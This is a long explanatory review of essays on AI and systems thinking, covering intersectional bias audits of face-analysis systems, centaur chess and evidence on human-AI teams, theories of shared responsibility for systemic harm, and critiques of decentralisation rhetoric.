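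The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term **intersectionality** in 1989 to describe how people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can suffer harms that are missed when each group is considered separately. Her best-known case is a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it later laid off workers by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though they were white. Costanza-Chock writes that the court also found too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general, while Crenshaw writes that it dismissed the race claim and suggested that the women join another race discrimination suit against the company. In both accounts, the court would not let them argue that the company had discriminated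 against them as Black women.

Crenshaw also noticed that some courts made Black women use statistics for all women, which hid the problem, while others allowed only statistics for Black women, who were usually too few for a statistically valid result. American law now partly reflects her view. A federal appeals court accepted in 1980 that an employer can discriminate against Black women in particular, and California added combinations of characteristics to its civil rights law in 2024.

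### What a single-axis audit misses

Costanza-Chock's most practical claim is that audits of AI systems repeat the court's mistake. Most audits in 2018 were **single-axis**, meaning they compared error rates by race or by gender, but not by both together. To see how much this can hide, suppose an auditor tests a system on 560 people.

| Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 180 | 18 | 10% |
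| White women | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Black men | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Black women | 20 | 8 | 40% |

An audit by gender finds 26 errors among 200 women (13%) and 36 among 360 men (10%). An audit by race gives the same figures, 13% for Black people and 10% for white people. Both gaps look modest. Neither audit shows that the system fails Black women four times as often as anyone else, and the system looks better in both if the auditor tests fewer Black women.

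Splitting the data brings back the courts' other problem, small samples. With 8 errors in 20 people, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 19% to 64%. The auditor can still be fairly sure that something is wrong, since a system with a true error rate of 10% would make 8 or more errors in 20 about once in 2,400 tries. But if the true rate for Black women were 20%, the auditor would expect only 4 errors, and a system with a 10% rate would make 4 or more about 13% of the time. The auditor would need roughly 200 people in each group to tell 20% from 10% reliably.

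Each added attribute makes the groups smaller and more numerous, which worsens the problem. Six yes-or-no attributes make $2^6 = 64$ groups, so 560 people would leave fewer than nine in each on average, and with 64 comparisons some groups will look badly treated by chance. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong described the dilemma that an auditor who keeps splitting groups never finishes, while one who stops may miss the group that the system harms. An auditor therefore needs a reason from outside the data to choose which groups to check.

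### Gender Shades

Costanza-Chock's example of a proper audit is *Gender Shades* (2018) by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. To deal with the small numbers, they collected a new test set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by skin type and as male or female. About 270 of the photographs showed darker-skinned women. They then ran three commercial products that guess a person's gender on the photographs.

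The products misclassified between 20.8% (Microsoft) and 34.7% (IBM) of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's figures follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. Its error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, so no single-axis audit would have shown the 34.7% rate for darker-skinned women.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 17% for IBM and 4.1% for the Chinese product Face++, which had started at 34.5%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Being named in the first study evidently led companies to improve, but had no such effect on their competitors. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST reported its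 tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, which match identities rather than guess gender. Many of them wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although the most accurate showed much smaller differences.

The essay praises *Gender Shades* but, oddly, does not mention a limit of the study's design. *Gender Shades* labeled every face male or female and counted a product as correct when it gave the same label. An audit designed that way could never have found what happened to Costanza-Chock in Detroit, however many combinations of race and gender it covered. *How Computers See Gender* (2019), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues, did examine such errors. It found that commercial services misclassified trans men as women up to 38% of the time. The services also misclassified every nonbinary person because they could only answer "male" or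 "female", a problem that more test data cannot fix. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering to infer gender from faces.

### Intersectional audits in law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires much of what Costanza-Chock asked for. Employers who use automated tools to select job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The city's rules require these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so results for Black women must be reported separately.

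The rules share the method's weaknesses. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although bias would often affect these groups. The required sex categories are male and female, and the audit doesn't have to cover disability or age. The rules also set no failing ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised New York City's enforcement of the law, which relied on complaints, because the city had received only two in two years. City officials had found one problem in a review of 32 companies,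 while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, but does not prescribe results for combined groups.

### The matrix of domination

An audit can show whether a system treats groups unequally, but not whether anyone should have built it. To address the second question, Costanza-Chock uses sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's **matrix of domination**, which models race, class, gender and other forms of oppression as interlocking systems that people experience and resist on three levels.

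On the personal level, Costanza-Chock's example is an account form that offers only two genders. On the community level, it is Facebook's moderation guidelines, which protected white men but not Black children. Facebook protected a group only if all the traits defining it were on a list, which included race and sex but not age. On the institutional level, the Department of Homeland Security wanted software to sort good immigrants from bad ones by their social media posts. After protests, the department said this was not yet possible and planned to hire 180 people to monitor immigrants' profiles by hand.

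The immigration case best shows why the matrix is useful. Even if the software had made equally few errors for every race and gender and so passed an intersectional audit, the objection to watching 100,000 people's posts would have been just as strong. Dropping the software did not remove the objection either. But the matrix is mainly a guide to where an investigator should look. Costanza-Chock names no observation that would show an AI system to be free of domination, whereas a claim about error rates can be proved false.

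### Who decides

The essay ends with the ten principles of the Design Justice Network, which thirty designers, artists, technologists and organisers first drafted at a Detroit workshop in 2015. Under these principles, designers should put the people affected by a design at the centre and judge it by its impact rather than their intentions. They should act as facilitators, treat everyone as an expert on their own experience, share their tools, and look for what already works locally before inventing anything. Communities should lead the work and control its results. Costanza-Chock finds this close to Ito's participant design, though Ito asks designers to be humble rather than to hand over control.

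Costanza-Chock reworked the essay into *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2020), the introduction to the book *Design Justice*. By then more than 300 people and organisations had adopted the principles. The new version keeps the airport story and adds a blue button and a pink one. It no longer mentions the Singularity in the sentence about what AI might do to people on the margins, or Ito in the passage on the manifesto.

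The introduction also lists other people burdened by airport security: Black women whose hair officers search, Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads, and disabled people with prostheses. These examples bear on who can speak for a community. Costanza-Chock knew about groin alarms from experience but relied on research for other problems, citing ProPublica's journalists on the hair searches and the sociologist Simone Browne on the headwraps. Costanza-Chock acknowledges the limits of one standpoint, mentioning white skin, US citizenship and a post at MIT, and credits the term "design justice" to the network. A later chapter argues that hiring more diverse designers is not enough and that communities need real power over the work, but this leaves open who within a community gets to use that power.

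The travellers in this section would already disagree about the choice of officer. Petosky is a woman whom officers insisted on treating as a man, Mr Rocha is a man who asked for a female officer, and Costanza-Chock wanted neither a male nor a female officer. Before 2025 travellers could ask for an officer of their own gender, which suits only Petosky. Letting every traveller choose would suit Petosky and Mr Rocha and perhaps help Costanza-Chock, but officers have a stake as well, and the Department of Homeland Security defends its present policy on grounds of women's comfort and safety. Under the principles, a designer should centre those who are "directly impacted", and all of these people are. The matrix implies siding with whoever has less power, which may settle a dispute between the department and trans travellers but helps little when the travellers disagree with each other.

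Mona Sloane and colleagues raised a different worry in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020. They warned that companies can consult people, take their unpaid work and change nothing, and that a process that suits one place does not transfer easily to a system that millions use. Costanza-Chock's later work partly addresses these problems by making demands of the state, which has powers that a workshop lacks. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, called for laws that require audits, make companies disclose the results, and involve the people most likely to be harmed.

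The scanner is a fair test of both approaches. TSA credited its 2022 reforms to "close partnership with community stakeholders", but it kept all the control, so by the network's standard this was not design justice. The agency put new software in about 340 airports in little more than a year, but it could also withdraw whatever it had granted. In February 2025 it did so for its transgender officers in a single day, which is a strong argument for community control. But nobody is offering communities control of airport security. Mittereder has instead sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the same law under which the women at General Motors lost their case.

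## The other eight winning essays

In *How To Become A Centaur*, Nicky Case (2018) argues that a human and an AI working together outperform either one alone, and that pairing them also solves the problem of getting AI to share human goals. The theme suited the journal, since MIT Media Lab had introduced the third issue by asking whether AI's promise lay in "intelligence augmentation in collaboration with machines". Case's claim is also the easiest to test of those in the ten essays.

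### Centaur chess

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he played the first match of **centaur** chess, in which each side is a human with a chess program. Case's main evidence is a 2005 online tournament that admitted grandmasters, supercomputers and mixed teams, and was won by a mixed team. Case attributes this to grandmasters being good at long-term strategy but poor at looking ahead through millions of moves, while programs have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

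The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, don't fit this explanation well. They were American amateurs who ran three computers at once, so they can hardly have supplied a grandmaster's strategy. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for using the machines. The full essay later makes a similar point, that the hard part of a human-AI team is how the two are combined, the plus sign between them, rather than the human or the AI.

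The tournament's timing also favored centaurs, because the best programs had only just overtaken the best humans. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that at a similar event in 2014 centaurs won 53 games and unaided programs won 42. If the two sides were equally strong, centaurs would do at least that well about 15% of the time. In December 2017, two months before Case's essay, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the day, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Grandmasters admired its long-term strategy, which was supposed to be the human's contribution to a centaur team.

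Human help now adds little or nothing to the best chess programs. Centaur chess survives only as correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any program. In recent world championship finals, they have drawn nearly every game. A patient expert may still steer a program towards a slightly better line, but this barely affects the results. At normal speeds, a human who overrules the program is nearly always making a mistake.

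### The No Free Lunch theorem

Case anticipated that AI might catch up on the dimensions where humans excel, and drew some hope from the "No Free Lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$ that never try the same answer twice,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

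Here $f$ is a problem, represented as a table that scores every possible answer, and $d_m$ is the list of scores a method finds in its first $m$ tries. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does exactly as well as blind guessing. Case concludes that an intelligence has to specialise, as a squirrel's does, and that humans may therefore stay ahead of computers on some dimensions.

The weakness in this argument is that the theorem averages over all problems, and almost none of them has any pattern. Take problems with 1,024 possible answers, each either right or wrong. There are $2^{1024}$ such problems, but fewer than $2^{1000}$ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits. So fewer than one problem in 16 million has a description even 3% shorter than the full table of right and wrong answers. Chess and medicine are among the few problems with patterns, and on those one method can beat another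 every time. If AI beats humans on some problems, the theorem guarantees humans an advantage on others, but those may all be patternless tables that nobody wants to search. The theorem also applies to centaurs, because a human with an AI is just another method and on average does no better than the rest.

### Teams outside chess

The best evidence on human-AI teams comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

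| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than its better member would have done alone. A little arithmetic explains why. Suppose the AI is right in a share $A$ of cases and the human overrules it in a share $q$. If the human is right in a share $h$ of those overruled cases and the AI in a share $a$ of them, then

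$$\text{team accuracy} = A + q\,(h - a)$$

A human improves on the AI only by being right more often than the AI when the two disagree. In one experiment that Vaccaro and her co-authors discuss, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. The people who were bad at spotting fake reviews were also bad at judging when to trust the AI.

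This is weaker evidence against Case than it looks. In nearly all the experiments, a human saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Case recommended that people choose the questions and machines find the answers, and hardly any of the experiments divided the work that way.

Newer studies point in both directions. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, gave 92 doctors difficult cases to manage. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 by itself. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), reports a worse result from a trial with 1,298 people in Britain. The language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the written cases directly. Members of the public who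 consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The problem was in how people and models worked together, as people left out symptoms or missed the right suggestion when it came.

The result most favourable to Case comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, of more than 100,000 women, software rated each mammogram for risk, and the rating determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that this method found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers that surface between screenings. In this trial the division of labour was designed in advance. But the trial had no group screened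 by software alone, so although it shows that AI helps radiologists, it doesn't show whether radiologists still help the AI. The language models in the other two trials were also far weaker than those of late 2026, and if the pattern in the table holds, stronger models will make it harder for a human to add anything.

### Whose goals?

Case thought that pairing people with AI would also answer the moral question of how to make sure that AIs share human goals: "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em!" This question hardly arises in chess, because the rules fix the goal for everyone. Elsewhere, a human-AI team, or centaur, brings in only the goals of its human member, who could be a fraudster using a language model.

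The person in the team may not be in charge, either. In *The Reverse Centaur* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow defines a "reverse centaur" as someone who serves a machine, "a machine head on a human body". One of his examples is the Amazon driver who is marked down when cameras in the van detect a glance in the wrong direction. Case's moral hope also depends on the technical claim that the human makes the team stronger. While that is true, a company that wants to win has a selfish reason to keep a human. Once the human makes the team weaker, someone has to insist on human control despite the worse performance, and Case's argument gives nobody a reason to do so.

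### Ghazavi: harm without a culprit

Vafa Ghazavi, a doctoral student at Oxford when he won, gives the manifesto its most direct support. He argues in "Systems Justice" that reductionism has narrowed theories of justice as well as science. These theories look for someone who is sufficiently to blame for a harm and give that person the duty to repair it. But many grave harms come from companies, states and ordinary people all pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, so nobody appears to be responsible because nobody has done anything blameworthy.

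Ghazavi takes the financial crisis of 2008 as an example. When the Queen asked academics at the London School of Economics why no one had seen it coming, a group of experts wrote back that many clever people had together failed to imagine the risk to the system as a whole. He expects AI to cause harm in the same way, as competing companies and states make separate advances that add up to something none of them intended.

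The philosopher Derek Parfit described a simpler version of this problem, in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that raises the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, the torturers cause agony. Ghazavi accepts that arguments like Parfit's show how a tiny contribution can be wrong, but he replies that they assume a predictable link between each act and the total, and that this link disappears in a system full of feedback.

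He builds instead on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who contributes to an unjust social process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. In her best-known example, the clothing trade, shoppers are not liable for sweatshop conditions but still have reason to act with others to change them. How much a person should do depends on their power, privilege, interests and ability to work with others. Like Ito, Ghazavi follows Meadows in trying to change a system's goals and paradigm, which gives artists and writers a role alongside regulators. He would also keep legal liability, and he wants institutions to experiment and revise because they cannot predict how a society will respond.

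This fills a gap in the manifesto, where Ito hoped for a change of culture but did not explain why any particular person had a duty to help bring it about. Ghazavi's revised chapter, *Systems Justice, AI, and the Moral Imagination* (2021), moves even closer to Ito by quoting the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy's view that the "familiar divide between people and the natural world" is no longer useful.

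His attack on other philosophers goes too far, though. He writes that they have almost entirely neglected complex systems, but he never discusses John Rawls, the best-known liberal theorist of justice. Rawls made the basic structure of society the main subject of justice partly because many individually fair transactions can add up to an unfair result.

Ghazavi also appeals to the "butterfly effect", by which a small act can have very large consequences. That is poor guidance, since a small good act could just as easily set off a disaster. In one of his own historical examples, about 300,000 people in England boycotted sugar in the 1790s to oppose slavery. The boycott's effect came from many refusals added together, rather than from any one refusal having large consequences. He admits that shared responsibility leaves open who should do what, and asks readers to tolerate the ambiguity, which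 would be little help to an AI engineer deciding whether to resign.

### Gary Zhexi Zhang: who runs the network

The artist Gary Zhexi Zhang, then a graduate student at MIT, is wary of the vocabulary that Ito and Ghazavi share. He opens *Systems Seduction* (2021) by citing the manifesto as a sign that cybernetics is again being used to understand complex social and environmental problems. He traces today's obsession with data and simulation to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that used a computer model called World3 to warn that the world system would collapse within a century if nothing changed.

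Zhang could have taken this point further, because the lead author of that report was Meadows, whose advice about changing systems Ito relies on. Work in the tradition that Ito sets against reduction had itself reduced the world's population, industry and resources to one set of equations.

Zhang's main example is blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. In a passage in the blog post *The aesthetics of decentralisation*, he calls its history so far "a tale of financial speculation" that has rewarded bankers and venture capitalists. He sees the same pattern in the sharing economy and social media, where centralised corporations keep the value that millions of scattered people produce. He writes that "the network is not identical to the commons", and that services that work for the common good are easy enough to imagine but would need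 governance, "by nationalization or other means".

The record supports him. In 2016 a thief drained about 3.6 million units of the currency ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain and was supposed to have no managers. Ethereum's leading developers proposed rewriting the ledger to undo the theft, and most of the network followed them. Many holders welcomed this, but it showed that somebody could lead the network. In *Dissecting the DAO* (2022), the analysis firm Chainalysis studied ten large organisations governed by the votes of digital token holders and found that under 1% of the holders had 90% of the voting power.

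Zhang's warning applies to the manifesto's own language. In the text that Arista and colleagues reprint, Ito's "collaborative model" for AI is an ecosystem. An ecosystem has no owner, but a computer network can have one even when its diagram has no centre. Although Ito distrusts concentrated power, his image of self-regulation doesn't address who set up the feedback loops or who can switch them off.

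In his master's thesis, *The aesthetics of decentralization*, Zhang (2019) explains the attraction of such images by describing a "circuit of desire" that runs through technical systems, so that people want a decentralised network partly for what it seems to promise about society. He has not given up on systems thinking, and like Ito he asks people to approach complex systems with humility, but he doesn't expect humility to replace politics.

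### The remaining five

Snoweria Zhang, a research fellow at MIT's Senseable City Lab, retells "Snow White" as a story about AI. In *The Wicked Queen's Smart Mirror* (2021), the mirror is a voice assistant with a camera, links to the kingdom's other mirrors and a measure of beauty, which it might have learned from *People* magazine's annual list or from users' votes. Engineers could easily build such a mirror, but Zhang objects to the values inside it, a single standard that prizes youth and pale skin. A truly smart mirror would tell the Queen that her obsession was reductive and futile, and then, Zhang jokes, recommend seven products to brighten her skin. Something similar had already happened in 2016, when the organisers of an online contest called Beauty.AI had algorithms judge about 6,000 selfies and only one of the 44 winners had dark skin. The story is also a good reply to Case, because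 the Queen's partnership with the mirror, in which she chooses the question and it finds the answer, leads to attempted murder.

Cathryn Klusmeier's essay is about what MIT News calls "the fluid boundaries of non-communicable disease". Non-communicable diseases are illnesses such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease, which people do not catch from one another. The boundary is looser than the name suggests, since nearly all cervical cancers result from a virus that passes from person to person.

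Jaclyn Sawyer wrote about what social workers can contribute to systems built on data, according to MIT News. She is a social worker who, according to MyData's *Jaclyn Sawyer*, built her charity's analytics team around design justice, Costanza-Chock's subject. One example of reduction in her field is the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities used to turn a homeless person's life into a score, which helped to determine who got housing first. Researchers found that it tended to give white people higher priority, and its developer announced at the end of 2020 that it would phase the tool out. Unlike an analyst who has only the scores, a caseworker who knows the applicants could notice that a low score reflects someone's reluctance to describe trauma to a stranger.

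Kat Holmes and Molly McCue, who wrote "Myth and the Making of AI", both came from outside AI research. MIT News describes Holmes as the founder of two ventures that promote inclusion in product development and digital services, and McCue as a writer and musician whose non-profit helps artists and churches create together. Judging by its title, their essay shares a theme with those of Case and Snoweria Zhang, who both thought the stories people tell about AI affect what they build.

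Heidi Dangelmaier's "The Truth Will Set Us Free" promises to end reductionism "according to girls". A year earlier, in *Getting girls in STEM & the dangers of forgetting that Science is Art*, Dangelmaier and Hermann (2017) argued that campaigns to encourage girls into science reinforce the bias they are meant to remove. They also argued that people should stop feeling sorry for disadvantaged girls and start fearing a science that girls have not reformed. This resembles Costanza-Chock's point that hiring more diverse designers is not enough. But the biography printed with the article credits Dangelmaier with "exponential growth in over 20 industries", and her and her teams of girls with finding "a universal algorithm for forecasting market tipping points". Ito wrote his manifesto against both exponential growth and the idea of a single formula for a complex system.
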